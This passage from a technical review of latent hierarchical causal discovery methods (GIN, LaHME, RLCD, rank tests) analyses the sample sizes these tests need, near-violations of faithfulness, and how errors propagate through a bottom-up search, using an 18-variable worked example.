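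1. Test each pair of active variables against all the others with GIN, and record the pairs that pass. Then try larger groups among the variables left over, which can find clusters whose members cause one another.
2. Merge clusters that further GIN tests show to have the same parent. Attach a cluster to an existing latent variable if that is its parent, and otherwise add a new one.
3. Replace the children in the active set with their latent parent, and use the values of one of its measured descendants as its surrogate.

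Once the search has found the latent variables, GIN tests determine the causal order within clusters whose members influence one another. Rank tests then remove unnecessary links.

The rank-based search in *Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints* uses all the pure measured descendants as surrogates, whereas LaHME uses only one. In the second round of the 18-variable example, X1 could be the surrogate for L1 and X4 for L2. This pair should fail GIN in the first round, when the other variables include X2 and X5, but pass in the second, when the other variables are surrogates for L3 to L6 and M1 is the only source they share with X1 and X4.

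The simulations used four graphs with up to 13 measured variables, ten random datasets for each graph and sample size, and coefficients between 0.5 and 2 in absolute value. The noise terms were squares of exponential variables. Their kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, is about 88, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. The data were therefore unusually favourable to a method that needs non-Gaussian noise. The table gives the share of runs in which LaHME made any error in the graph, including a wrong edge direction.

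| Graph | N = 1,000 | N = 5,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Case 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Case 3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Case 4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The method failed in 7 of 40 runs at 1,000 observations, 3 of 40 at 5,000 and none at 10,000. With only ten runs per graph, these estimates are rough. A method that failed a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding in all ten runs.

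The two tetrad-based algorithms, BuildPureClusters and FOFC, failed in every run. These failures provide little evidence about rank tests, because neither algorithm can find hierarchies or directions. On the first graph, FOFC found the right number of latent variables at 5,000 and 10,000 observations but still had an error rate of 1. The experiments did not include a rank-based algorithm for hierarchies.

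LaHME did worse on larger graphs, even with 10,000 observations. The error rate was 0 with 4 latent and 6 measured variables, 0.1 with 10 and 12, and 0.4 with 22 and 24. (The published table's heading reverses the latent and measured counts. A tree that splits three ways at the root and two ways at each lower latent variable has the counts given here.) The running time rose from 35 seconds to 41 minutes.

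Xie and colleagues also made the noise in the measured variables normal but kept the noise in the latent variables non-Gaussian. At 10,000 observations, the error rates became 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.3. The method still works because the dependence that GIN must detect comes from shared latent noise. Normal noise in the measured variables hides some of that dependence, which may explain the extra errors.

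In the 2020 experiments, the GIN algorithm's failures on one graph look like false merges from low power. The graph had three latent variables with three measured children each. The algorithm failed in three of ten runs at 500 observations, two at 1,000 and none at 2,000. At 500 observations, it missed 20% of the latent variables on average and assigned 19% of the measured variables to the wrong latent variable. These figures are about what three runs would produce if each merged all three clusters into one. At 1,000 observations, both figures were 6%, which is consistent with two runs that each merged two clusters.

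LaHME recovered a published model of multitasking from a real dataset of only 202 observations. The model has nine measured variables, three latent variables above them and a single latent variable at the top. The published model may be wrong, and one dataset is not enough to estimate how often the method would succeed at that sample size.

Xie and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that the original GIN algorithm may perform poorly in small samples, both because independence tests become less accurate as Z grows and because estimating higher-order statistics takes far more observations than estimating covariances.

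### Conditional independence tests for a first skeleton

RLCD builds its first skeleton by testing for conditional independence, that is, whether some measured variables separate two others. Its rank tests assume linear relations. For continuous variables, no useful test of conditional independence can exist without assumptions of this kind.

Suppose a test of whether X and Y are independent given Z rejects independence at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which it holds. Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2020) that the test then also rejects at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which X and Y are dependent given Z, however strong the dependence or large the sample.

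The reason is that Z can contain information too fine for a test to find. For example, the distant decimal places of Z might encode X almost exactly, leaving only a tiny random remainder unrelated to Y. Y then adds nothing about X once Z is known, so X and Y are conditionally independent given Z. But unless the analyst knows the encoding, the data look just like data in which X and Y are dependent given Z. A test that rarely rejects when X and Y are conditionally independent must therefore also rarely reject when they are dependent in this way.

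A usable test of conditional independence must therefore restrict the possible distributions, for example to linear relations with normal noise. The theorem does not apply to unconditional independence, where shuffling gives a correct error rate without such restrictions. GIN benefits from this because it removes the latent variable by subtraction instead of conditioning on it, but shuffling no longer guarantees the correct error rate when the weights are estimated.

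The 2026 survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* describes correct test results as arguably the most fragile of the usual assumptions in practice. It also lists error control in small samples as an open problem and notes that tests lose power as the analyst conditions on more variables.

In the 18-variable example, conditioning quickly weakens the correlation between X1 and X10, even though all the relations are linear and normal. No measured variable separates the two, so the skeleton should keep their link, but a single failure to reject independence is enough to delete it. Their correlation is 0.168, and it drops to 0.10 given X2 and to 0.06 given X2 and X11. With 200 observations and a significance level of 0.05, a partial correlation test would fail to reject about 71% of the time given X2 and 87% of the time given both.

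## Why higher levels need more samples

A bottom-up search can measure a latent variable only through its descendants. Each level up adds links between the latent variables and the data, and every link weakens the correlations. The tests near the top of a hierarchy therefore need many more observations than those at the bottom.

### The power to reject one false pair

The power of a rank test depends on the smallest canonical correlation that should be non-zero. When the true rank is 2 and the null hypothesis is rank at most 1, this is the second canonical correlation, c. It raises the test statistic by about −N·log(1 − c²), or roughly Nc².

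For 80% power in a two-by-two test at a level of 0.05, the true value has to lie 0.842 standard errors beyond the threshold of 1.96, because a normal variable falls at least that far below its mean 20% of the time. The statistic therefore has to rise by (1.96 + 0.842)² = 7.85, which requires

**N ≈ 7.85 / (−log(1 − c²)).**

In the 18-variable example, c is 0.329 for {X1, X4} against {X2, X5}, so rejecting this false pair takes about 69 observations. Bartlett's correction would add about four. In the second round, the search must reject {L1, L4} against {L2, L5}. With X1 and X10 as surrogates on one side and X4 and X13 on the other, the correlations in the block are 0.240 and 0.168. The second canonical correlation is (0.240 − 0.168)/(1 − 0.168) = 0.087, so the test needs about 1,040 observations.

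The rank-based search uses all three children of each latent variable as surrogates, which raises c to 0.146. But the block now has six rows and six columns, so the degrees of freedom increase from 1 to 25. This adds noise to the statistic, so 80% power requires a rise of 22.8 instead of 7.85. Both c and the required rise grow by a factor of about 2.9, so the extra surrogates don't reduce the number of samples needed.

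| False pair | Surrogates | c | Degrees of freedom | Observations for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {X1, X4} against {X2, X5} | None | 0.329 | 1 | 69 |
| {X1, X4} against the other 16 variables | None | 0.403 | 15 | 106 |
| {L1, L4} against {L2, L5} | One child each | 0.087 | 1 | 1,040 |
| {L1, L4} against {L2, L5} | Three children each | 0.146 | 25 | 1,050 |
| {L1, L4} against {L2, L5} | Average of three children each | 0.146 | 1 | 360 |
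| {L1, L4} against {L2, L3, L5, L6} | Three children each | 0.193 | 55 | 820 |

The second and last rows are the tests that the search runs, and the second round needs about eight times as many observations as the first. The fifth row is a possible improvement. The average of X1, X2 and X3 is a less noisy measure of L1 than any one of them, and it adds only one row to the block. But averaging works only if the cluster is correct and either its loadings all have the same sign or the analyst has reversed the variables with negative loadings.

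An 80% chance of passing one test is far from enough for a correct hierarchy. The second round has nine false pairs, and accepting any of them would merge the children of M1 with those of M2. To keep the total risk below 5%, it is enough for each test to fail with probability at most 0.05/9. With one surrogate each, this takes about 2,690 observations. The first round has 135 false pairs but needs only about 250 observations for the same guarantee, because its signal is stronger. Signal strength matters much more than the number of tests, since the required sample size grows roughly with 1/c² but only with the logarithm of the number of tests.

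### The cost of each level

The second round of the 18-variable example is harder because L1 and L4 are further from the data than X1 and X4, and because their parents are more alike. The correlation between M1 and M2 is 0.7, while that between L1 and L2 is 0.49. If M1 and M2 also had a correlation of 0.49, the second-round test with single surrogates would need about 400 observations instead of 1,040. Distance from the data therefore accounts for a factor of about 6, and the similarity of the parents for another factor of 2.6.

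The similarity of the parents can matter more than the distance. If M1 and M2 had a correlation of 0.95, the same test would need about 32,400 observations.

To isolate the effect of distance, the table uses a regular tree in which every latent variable has three children, every link has a correlation of 0.7, and the parents of each false pair are siblings. It gives the number of observations needed for 80% power in two-by-two tests.

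| Level of the variables tested | c with one surrogate each | Observations with one surrogate each | Observations with the average of all measured descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured variables | 0.329 | 69 | 69 |
| First latent level | 0.139 | 404 | 150 |
| Second latent level | 0.064 | 1,930 | 223 |
| Third latent level | 0.030 | 8,570 | 280 |

With single surrogates, each level adds one link on each side of the block, which multiplies the correlations by 0.7². The required sample size depends on the square of c, so high in the tree each level multiplies the sample size by 1/0.7⁴, or about 4.2. The factor would be 16 for links of 0.5 and 1.5 for links of 0.9.

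With averages, the number of samples needed rises much more slowly and never exceeds about 420, however tall the tree. Each latent variable has three times as many measured descendants as a variable one level below it, and averaging over more descendants compensates for their greater distance from the latent variable.

### Near-violations of faithfulness

These sample sizes apply to links of known strength, but an analyst does not know how strong the links are. According to *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (2015), James Robins and colleagues proved in 2003 that no procedure for estimating features of the causal structure is uniformly consistent under the faithfulness assumption, even without latent variables. This means that no single sample size guarantees a small risk of error for every population that satisfies the assumptions.

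*Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2012) illustrates near-violations of faithfulness with three measured variables. X1 causes X2, and both cause X3. The covariance of X1 and X2 given X3 is proportional to a₁₃·a₂₃ − a₁₂, where each a is the coefficient of a link. If a₁₃ is 0.8, a₂₃ is 0.5 and a₁₂ is 0.4, the covariance is zero, and the PC algorithm deletes the real link between X1 and X2. If a₁₂ is 0.41, faithfulness holds, but a test of this covariance would still almost always miss the link.

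Zhang and Spirtes responded in 2003 with a stronger assumption, in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*. Under strong faithfulness, every partial correlation is either forced to be zero by the graph or greater in absolute value than some positive constant λ. Uniform consistency is then possible, however small λ is. They suggest that an assumption of this kind is close to necessary unless the analyst has substantial background knowledge.

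Unlike exact unfaithfulness, violations of strong faithfulness have a positive probability. Uhler and colleagues calculated how much of the coefficient space they fill when each coefficient is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1. For a tree with p variables, the share is at least

1 − (1 − λ)^(p−1),

because the assumption fails whenever one of the p − 1 links has a coefficient smaller than λ. Loops in the graph add many more ways to fail. The table applies their lower bounds to three graphs with ten variables.

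| Graph | Share violating strong faithfulness, λ = 0.1 | Share, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | At least 61% | At least 9% |
| Single loop | At least 99% | At least 37% |
| One variable causes eight others, which all cause a tenth | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Detecting a correlation of 0.1 with 80% power takes about 780 observations, and detecting one of 0.01 takes about 78,500. Uhler and colleagues simulated random graphs with ten variables and an average of two neighbours each. The assumption failed for nearly all of these graphs at λ = 0.1, for about 90% at λ = 0.01, and for about 70% at λ = 0.001.

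These shares depend on drawing the coefficients from a uniform distribution, which produces many weak links. When the simulations excluded coefficients below 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in absolute value, violations became much rarer for trees, but fell less for single loops and hardly at all for the graph in the last row of the table. A partial correlation in a tree is small only when some link is weak or the path is long, but in a graph with many paths between two variables, strong effects can also cancel one another.

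The PC algorithm does not need every partial correlation to be large, so Uhler and colleagues repeated the analysis for a weaker condition that is essentially necessary for the algorithm to be consistent. The weaker condition helped considerably for single loops but made little difference for trees or for the graph with many paths.

### From partial correlations to ranks

Part of this analysis applies directly to rank tests. RLCD's first stage tests for zero partial correlations by checking for rank deficiencies, so it has the same weakness as the PC algorithm on graphs like these.

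The geometry that Uhler and colleagues described suggests a similar problem for the blocks that identify latent parents, which they did not study. A block is rank deficient when certain determinants are zero, and these determinants, like the partial covariances, are polynomials in the coefficients. Sampling error makes it hard to distinguish a truly rank-deficient block from one whose coefficients lie near the surface where the determinants are zero.

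Terms can't cancel in a tree, so the determinant for a false pair can be small only if the loadings are weak or the latent parents are almost identical. Cancellation is also impossible in Uhler and colleagues' trees.

Cancellation becomes possible when two measured variables share the same two latent parents, because their loadings can be nearly proportional. If one variable has loadings a₁ and a₂ and the other has b₁ and b₂, then a₁b₂ − a₂b₁ is zero when the loadings are exactly proportional. When the four loadings are uniform between −1 and 1, this difference lies within 0.05 of zero about 10% of the time. Excluding all loadings below 0.5 in absolute value reduces this only to about 9%, so strong links do not prevent near-violations when there are several paths. This calculation covers only one small block, but it agrees with the simulations of partial correlations.

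### Sample sizes for evolutionary trees

The first theorems about sample size came from biologists and mathematicians reconstructing evolutionary trees. Living species are the measured variables, extinct ancestors are the latent ones, and each position in a DNA sequence is an observation. In the simplest model, each position has one of two states, and a mutation changes that state along a link with probability p. The link then has a correlation of 1 − 2p, and correlations multiply along paths as they do in the linear model.

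Sample-size theorems cover whole classes of trees. *Hands-on introduction to sequence-length requirements in phylogenetics* explains that the sample requirement for a single tree means little, since a method that always returned that tree would be right without any data. The requirement for a class is therefore the largest requirement among its trees. Bounds on it usually depend on the number of leaves, the length of the shortest branch and the depth of the tree.

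The relevant depth is the effective depth, which is the largest distance from any latent variable to its nearest measured variable. It can differ from the height of the tree. For example, if every latent variable in a chain has a measured child, the effective depth is 1, however long the chain is.

Erdős, Steel and colleagues proved in *A few logs suffice to build (almost) all trees (I)* (1999) that, if the mutation probabilities are bounded, the required sequence length grows only as a power of log n for almost all trees with n leaves. In the worst case, it grows as a power of n. The 4.2 rule above suggests why. In a complete binary tree with links of 0.7, doubling the number of leaves adds one level, so a search with single surrogates would need about 4.2 times as many observations.

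Good scaling does not ensure good results on real data. According to lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin (2013), the dyadic closure method, which comes from this line of work, returns either the true tree or no tree, and "most often it will return no tree".

### The threshold in Steel's conjecture

The mathematician Mike Steel conjectured that depth would stop mattering if the links were strong enough. Daskalakis, Mossel and Roch, in *Evolutionary Trees and the Ising Model on the Bethe Lattice*, proved this for binary trees and the two-state model. The threshold is

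**2θ² = 1,**

where θ is the correlation of a link, so θ is about 0.707 and the mutation probability about 15%. If every link is stronger than this, the tree can be recovered with high probability from a number of observations proportional to log n. If every link is weaker and all the leaves are at the same distance from the root, the requirement grows as a power of n.

Their algorithm estimates each ancestor's states instead of relying on one leaf to represent it. At every position in the sequence, it takes a majority vote among the descendants a few levels down, then uses the results as votes for the next ancestor up. Above the threshold, the votes remove at least as much noise as the links add, so the estimates do not get worse with height, and an ancestor near the root is almost as easy to place as one near the leaves.

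With b children per latent variable, the condition for these votes is bθ² > 1. The same condition applies to averages of descendants in the linear model. The last column of the regular-tree table levels off because bθ² there is 3 × 0.49 = 1.47. With two children instead of three, bθ² would be 0.98, just below the threshold, and the averages would slowly lose their correlation with the variables at the top.

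The theorem also requires the branch lengths to be multiples of a small constant Δ, which Daskalakis and colleagues assume for technical reasons. The number of observations needed is proportional to (log n + log 1/δ)/min(Δ², f²), where δ is the permitted probability of error and f is the shortest branch length. A short branch joins two almost identical ancestors, so it has the same effect as a high correlation between M1 and M2.

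### Recursive grouping

*Learning Latent Tree Graphical Models* (Choi, Tan and colleagues, 2010) extended this kind of result to normal data. Its recursive grouping algorithm converts each correlation ρ into a distance, −log|ρ|, so that distances add up along a path. The difference between two siblings' distances to a third variable is the same for every third variable. The algorithm groups two variables when this difference varies by less than a cutoff, then replaces the siblings with their parent and continues upwards.

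It ignores distances above a second cutoff, because weak correlations give unreliable estimates. For trees whose effective depth stays constant as they grow, the algorithm recovers the structure with error probability at most η if

N > C·log(m/∛η),

where m is the number of measured variables. The theorem does not give a numerical value for C, and the two cutoffs have to suit the unknown tree. For comparison, the older neighbour-joining algorithm uses all the distances, and its known requirement grows exponentially with the diameter of the tree, the longest path between any two variables.

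Uhler and colleagues' result for trees is more restrictive than this logarithmic requirement. It allows the number of variables to grow only more slowly than the square root of the sample size, because the weakest link tends to get weaker as variables are added. Among p uniformly distributed coefficients, the smallest is typically about 1/p, and detecting it takes about p² observations. A theorem with a logarithmic requirement must therefore assume that every link stays above a fixed strength.

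In Choi and colleagues' simulations, effective depth mattered more than the number of latent variables. They drew link correlations between 0.2 and 0.8 and ran each method 200 times on three trees with about 80 measured variables. The easiest tree had two latent variables, and recursive grouping recovered it in every run with 1,000 observations. The hardest tree had 25 latent variables in two levels, far fewer than the 78 in the third tree, a chain.

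### A bound with explicit constants

*Spectral Methods for Learning Multivariate Latent Tree Structure* (Anandkumar, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2011) gives a bound with explicit constants. Its version of recursive grouping compares the three ways to split four measured variables into pairs. A test rules out a merge only if confidence intervals around the covariances clearly support a different split. Otherwise the merge remains possible, and the algorithm reduces the risk of a wrong merge by merging the most strongly correlated candidates first.

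When each latent node is a single variable, the algorithm recovers the tree with probability at least 1 − η if

**N > 200·B·t/s² + 7·M²·t/s, where s = (γ_min²/γ_max)(1 − ρ_max).**

- γ_min is the weakest correlation that the algorithm has to rely on. For each latent variable, the analyst takes the best available measured variables in three different directions and finds the weakest correlation among them.
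- γ_max is the largest correlation between two measured variables.
- ρ_max is the largest correlation between two latent variables.
- B and M limit the size of the measured variables. Both equal 1 if every variable takes only the values 1 and −1.
- t is 4·log(4dn/η), where n is the number of measured variables and d is at most 1 for single variables.

The number of leaves directly affects the required sample size only through the logarithm in t. Depth affects it through γ_min, which can shrink exponentially with the effective depth. The factor 1 − ρ_max accounts for latent variables that are hard to tell apart.

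The theorem does not apply to the 18-variable example because normal variables have no upper limit, but it does apply if the variables in the same tree take values 1 and −1 and have the same correlations. For these variables, γ_min is 0.168, γ_max is 0.49 and ρ_max is 0.7, which makes s about 0.017. For a failure probability of 5%, the bound requires about 19 million observations.

This is thousands of times more than the power calculations suggest. The bound has to hold for every tree with the same values of γ_min, γ_max and ρ_max, and its proof adds up several worst cases. It also grows faster with depth, as an extra level with links of 0.7 multiplies it by about 17, compared with 4.2 in the power calculations. The bound is therefore more useful for identifying what makes a tree difficult than for planning a study.

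Anandkumar and colleagues also allow each measured or latent node to be a vector. They stress that the bound does not explicitly depend on the dimension of the measured vectors. But B and M can grow with that dimension, because adding components of the same variance makes a vector longer, so the required number of samples can still increase.

### Graphs with several paths

All these bounds assume that only one path connects any two variables. The correlation between two variables is then the product of the link correlations along that path, so a lower limit on the strength of each link and an upper limit on the number of links give a lower limit on the correlation. With several paths, the correlation is a sum of products, which can be close to zero even when every link is strong.

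Suppose L1 affects L2 directly with a coefficient of 0.6 and also through L3, with coefficients of 0.7 and −0.8. The indirect effect is −0.56, so the correlation between L1 and L2 is only 0.04. If each has a measured child with a loading of 0.7, the children's correlation is 0.02, which takes about 20,400 observations to detect with 80% power. With the direct link alone, the children's correlation would be 0.29, which would take about 87 observations.

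Tests on four variables are also harder to interpret when a measured variable can have parents in different parts of the graph. In a tree, the paths among four leaves either split them into two pairs or meet at a single point, so a test has few possibilities to distinguish. Without the tree structure, the four variables may fit neither pattern.

Anandkumar and colleagues' model is somewhat more general than an ordinary tree because its nodes are vectors, so a node can represent a cover of k latent variables. But every latent node must have the same k, and the nodes must still form a tree. *Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints* allows covers of different sizes and several paths between them, but its correctness theorem is asymptotic and gives no sample size.

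Some of the reasoning for trees would still apply. If every test that an error-free run would make comes out right, the actual run is identical to it, so a bound needs to cover only those tests. The bound would depend on the logarithm of their number. It would also require a lower limit on the smallest non-zero canonical correlation in those tests, and when there are several paths, the strength of the links does not guarantee one. An analyst could assume such a limit, as strong faithfulness does for partial correlations, but the data could not confirm it for correlations too small to detect.

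## How one wrong decision alters later ones

In a bottom-up search, one wrong test result can cause errors in later tests that would otherwise come out right. It can join clusters that have different parents, remove variables from the active set too early, give a latent variable the wrong surrogates, make a cover too large or too small, or pass a wrong graph to later phases. How far the error spreads depends on which test goes wrong. *Differentiable Causal Discovery for Latent Hierarchical Causal Models* (Prashant, Ng and colleagues, 2024) gives error propagation as a reason to replace such searches with a method that fits the whole graph at once.

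### A false merge at the bottom

Suppose the search in the 18-variable example accepts {X3, X4} in the first round, and every other test gives the correct rank. The pair overlaps the clusters of both L1 and L2, so the merging rule puts X1 to X6 under one latent variable, L′. The search also rejects rank 1 for the other eight pairs that cross the two clusters, such as {X1, X5}, but these rejections do not prevent the merge because one accepted pair is enough to join two clusters.

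The error does not spread to higher levels of the hierarchy. In the second round, the surrogates of L′ are X1 to X6. M1 alone separates these six from the other 12 measured variables, so their block has rank 1, just as it would if they had a single parent. No second-round test therefore exposes the mistake, but the search still groups L′ with L3, keeps it apart from L4, and places M1 and M2 correctly. The output has seven latent variables instead of eight, and everything except L1 and L2 is correct.

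### A false merge higher up

Suppose the first round is correct but the second accepts {L1, L4}. This error is much more likely, because the test fails to reject about 74% of the time with 300 observations. The pair overlaps with {L1, L2, L3} and {L4, L5, L6}, so the merging rule gives all six L variables one parent in place of M1 and M2. The search then stops because nothing is left to group. The six clusters of measured variables are still correct.

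The outcome is different if {L1, L4} becomes a cluster by itself. This happens in a program that acts on each accepted pair at once, or when the tests wrongly reject the pairs that overlap with it. L1 and L4 then leave the active set, and a new variable, M′, takes their place. Its surrogates are X1 to X3 and X10 to X12, which have these correlations with the other measured variables:

| | X4 to X9 | X13 to X18 |
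|---|---|---|
| X1 to X3 | 0.240 | 0.168 |
| X10 to X12 | 0.168 | 0.240 |

Surrogates can replace a latent variable only if that variable separates them from all the other measured variables. If a single latent variable did this here, the two rows would be proportional. They are not, so the block has rank 2, and no such variable could have produced it.

When the search tests {M′, L2} against {L3, L5, L6}, the rank is 2, even though L1 and L2 have the same parent. The rank for {M′, L5} is also 2. The search therefore never groups L1 and L4 with their true siblings. More data would only make the rejections more certain, because the true rank of both blocks is 2. The search then groups L2 with L3 and L5 with L6, adds another latent variable to connect the two groups to M′, and ends with ten latent variables instead of eight.

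The merging rule can cause the same failure one level lower. If the search accepts {X3, X10}, it puts X1 to X3 and X10 to X12 under one latent variable, with the same unsuitable surrogates. It then ends with the correct number of latent variables, eight, but arranges them incorrectly.

### Wrong cover sizes and lost links

A missed cluster can lead to a cover of the wrong size. Dong and colleagues give an example with 16 measured variables, in which X14 and X15 are the children of one latent variable and X13 is not. If the search misses {X14, X15} and moves on to k = 2, it finds that {X13, X14, X15} has rank 2 against the other variables, which looks like a cluster with two latent parents. RLCD adds latent variables until a cover has k members, so the wrong k makes it add one that does not exist. The expected rank is then wrong in every later test that involves this cover. The opposite mistake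 occurs when a test fails to reject rank 1 for a block of rank 2, so a cover that should have two latent variables gets only one.

Low power can also make RLCD miss a true cluster. For a set of three candidates, its collider check retests three single variables and three pairs, and rejects the set if any of them appears rank-deficient. If each of these six tests had 90% power and the errors were independent, a true cluster would pass only 53% of the time.

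The third phase of the algorithm in *Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints* also removes a link between latent variables as soon as one candidate separating set gives a rank deficiency. With M1 as the root of the 18-variable example, this phase examines M1 together with L1, L2, L3 and M2. For the true link between M1 and L1, the other three variables form eight candidate sets, including the empty set. If each test had 95% power and the errors were independent, the link would survive all eight tests 66% of the time. The pseudocode also allows several ways of dividing the children between the two sides of a test, which gives the algorithm more chances to remove the link by mistake.

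### Reversing one answer at a time

The experiments in *Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints* and those of Dong and colleagues evaluate the finished graph, so they cannot separate an initial error from the later errors it causes. A more direct experiment would reverse one test result, keep every other rank exact, and compare the output with the true graph. The 18-variable example is small enough to do this by hand. The table covers the 153 first-round tests and the 15 second-round tests, using the published merging rule.

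| Reversed result | Cases | Effect on the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a pair with the same L parent, such as {X1, X2} | 18 | None |
| Accept a pair with different L parents under the same M, such as {X3, X4} | 54 | Two L variables merge, leaving seven latent variables |
| Accept a pair with L parents under different M variables, such as {X3, X10} | 81 | Two L variables merge, and an extra latent variable appears between M1 and M2 |
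| Reject a pair with the same M parent, such as {L1, L2} | 6 | None |
| Accept a pair with different M parents, such as {L1, L4} | 9 | M1 and M2 merge, leaving seven latent variables |

The 24 false rejections do no harm because the other two pairs in each cluster still connect it, but all 144 false acceptances change the graph.

The damage was also limited in an example from Dong and colleagues. RLCD analysed 10,000 observations from a graph with 16 measured and 4 latent variables and recovered all but two links, which they attribute to test errors. But one run cannot show how often errors stay this small, and with less data several tests are likely to give wrong results at once.

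### How many false merges to expect

In the first round, 135 of the 153 pairs have rank 2. If each had a 1% chance of false acceptance and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false merge would be 1 − 0.99¹³⁵ = 0.74. The union bound guarantees that this probability is at most 5% if the individual chances add up to no more than 5%, or about 0.04% per pair, whether or not the tests are independent.

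A 1% chance is realistic for a small sample. With 200 observations and a significance level of 0.05, the chance of false acceptance is about 1.8% for each of the 54 pairs whose L parents share an M parent, and about 0.1% for each of the other 81. This averages about one false acceptance per run. With 300 observations, the average falls to about one in every 40 runs.

### Why the tests are not independent

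All the tests use the same sample covariance matrix, whose entries vary together from sample to sample. In normal data, the estimated covariances of (X1, X2) and (X1, X3) have a correlation of 0.59, partly because both use the same values of X1. Even estimates with no variable in common, such as those for (X1, X2) and (X4, X5), have a correlation of 0.09. If a sample understates the correlations among the children of L1, all nine pairs that cross from L1 to L2 become harder to reject.

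Dependence does not change the expected number of false acceptances, which is 135 × 0.01 = 1.35 if each pair has a 1% chance. But it tends to concentrate them in fewer samples, which lowers the probability of having any. In the extreme case where the nine pairs between any two clusters always give the same result, there would be only 15 independent chances of a false merge, one for each pair of clusters, and the probability would be 0.14 instead of 0.74. The true probability for this search probably lies between the two. Several false acceptances between the same two clusters are no worse than one, since one already merges them.

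Dependence between tests makes false rejections more likely to break up a cluster. A cluster of three breaks up only if the search rejects at least two of its pairs, which would happen 0.7% of the time with independent tests at a level of 0.05. But the tests of {X1, X2} and {X1, X3} both depend on the noise in X1. If that noise happens to correlate with X10 in the sample, both pairs are more likely to be rejected, and rejecting both separates X1 from its siblings. The two test statistics have a correlation of about 0.25, which by a rough calculation doubles the risk to about 1.5% per cluster.

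Even then, the search partly recovers the cluster. It puts X2 and X3 under one latent variable, and in the next round it puts that variable and X1 under another. The output therefore has two latent variables in place of L1.

### Choosing the significance level

The table shows how the significance level affects both kinds of error in the first round with 200 observations. The third column assumes independent tests, so it somewhat understates the risk.

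| Significance level | Expected false rejections, out of 18 | Chance that a cluster breaks up | Expected false acceptances, out of 135 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.09 | Below 0.1% | 6.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 4% | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 16% | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 48% | 0.1 |

The merging rule makes a higher significance level than usual preferable, because it takes two false rejections among three pairs to break up a cluster but only one false acceptance among nine to merge two clusters. At 0.1, the search makes twice as many false rejections as at 0.05, but most of them do no harm, and it makes less than half as many false acceptances.

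RLCD's significance level of 0.005 would therefore be a poor choice for 200 observations. Dong and colleagues used at least 2,000 observations in their simulations, which would make false merges in the first round very unlikely in a tree like this one, even at that strict level. In the second round, each of the nine false pairs would still have about a 0.8% chance of being accepted.

For each method, the experiments used whichever of four significance levels, from 0.005 to 0.1, worked best. This makes the comparison fairer, but an analyst with real data can't choose the level this way because the true graph is unknown.

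### The order of the tests

The PC algorithm draws its conditioning sets only from variables that are still linked to the pair it is testing. Mistakenly deleting one link therefore affects which tests it runs later, and reordering the columns of a dataset can change the output. Diego Colombo and Marloes Maathuis analysed this problem in 2014. RLCD has the same problem because of its first phase. Prashant and colleagues also list sensitivity to testing order among the weaknesses of iterative searches.

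Order would not matter for the PC algorithm if every test were correct. When tests can be wrong, order can change the result, as in a cluster search that acts on each accepted pair immediately. Suppose that {X3, X4} would wrongly pass its test in a given sample. If the program starts with {X1, X2}, it gives them a parent and then adds X3 to the group. X3 leaves the active set before the program can test it with X4, so L1's cluster is correct. If the program starts with {X3, X4}, it wrongly gives those two variables a parent.

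The search in *Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints* partly avoids this problem, because it tests every subset before it merges any of them. But order still matters when the search unfolds covers, replacing them with their children, because it stops at the first choice of covers that gives a deficient set. RLCD likewise returns to k = 1 as soon as one choice of measured parents produces a cluster. If two choices would lead to conflicting clusters, the search keeps whichever it finds first.

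### What refinement can repair

Dong and colleagues write that an incorrect cluster "will not do harm to the identification of other substructures", which suggests that a later phase can correct it in isolation. In their appendix, they narrow this claim by allowing that the neighbours of the false cover may also be wrong. The proof relies on the theorem about bond sets, so the claim covers only mistakes that a greedy search makes with perfect tests.

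The reversed answers in the 18-variable example partly support the claim for sampling errors too, since the damage stays close to the false cover in every case. But all the other ranks were exact, and the tree has only two latent levels. Neither the proof nor this example covers several errors in the same run.

The second phase can correct an earlier mistake in a bond set because the covers found in the meantime provide new blocks to test.

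Refinement does not correct the false merge of {X3, X4}, however. To refine L′, the second phase removes it along with M1 and searches again among X1 to X6, L3 and M2. The surrogates of L3 are X7 to X9, and those of M2 are X10 to X18, so the new search tests {X3, X4} against the same 16 measured variables as before. Because the data are also the same, the p-value does not change and the search repeats the false merge. If {L1, L4} passed by mistake, refinement would likewise repeat the original test on the same 6-by-12 block. RLCD's refinement has this limitation too, because it reruns the cluster search on the same data.

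The merged set X1 to X6 meets the definition of a bond set, because M1 separates it from the other measured variables and also separates X7 to X9 from X10 to X18. However, the refinement theorem guarantees a repair only if the new tests give the correct ranks.

The eight rejected pairs between the two clusters in the first round were evidence against the merge. Dong and colleagues recognise that test results can contradict one another in finite samples, but their program explicitly prevents only one such conflict, a loop of arrows. The false merge of L1 and L2 creates no loop, so it passes this check.

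## Accuracy measured at realistic sample sizes

Refinement repeats most sampling errors instead of correcting them, so experiments are needed to measure how many remain in the finished graph. In a simulation, researchers choose the true graph, generate data from it and compare the algorithm's output with that graph. Real data don't allow this comparison, so they provide weaker evidence.

### Simulated hierarchies

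The simulations in *Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints* cover three kinds of graph. The general hierarchies have 13 to 22 measured variables and 7 to 15 latent ones. The tree has 24 measured variables, in eight clusters of three, and 11 latent variables. The measurement model has four latent variables with three measured children each, and no upper levels. Coefficients are uniform between 0.5 and 5 in absolute value, with either sign. The noise is normal with a variance between 1 and 5, or uniform between −2 and 2.

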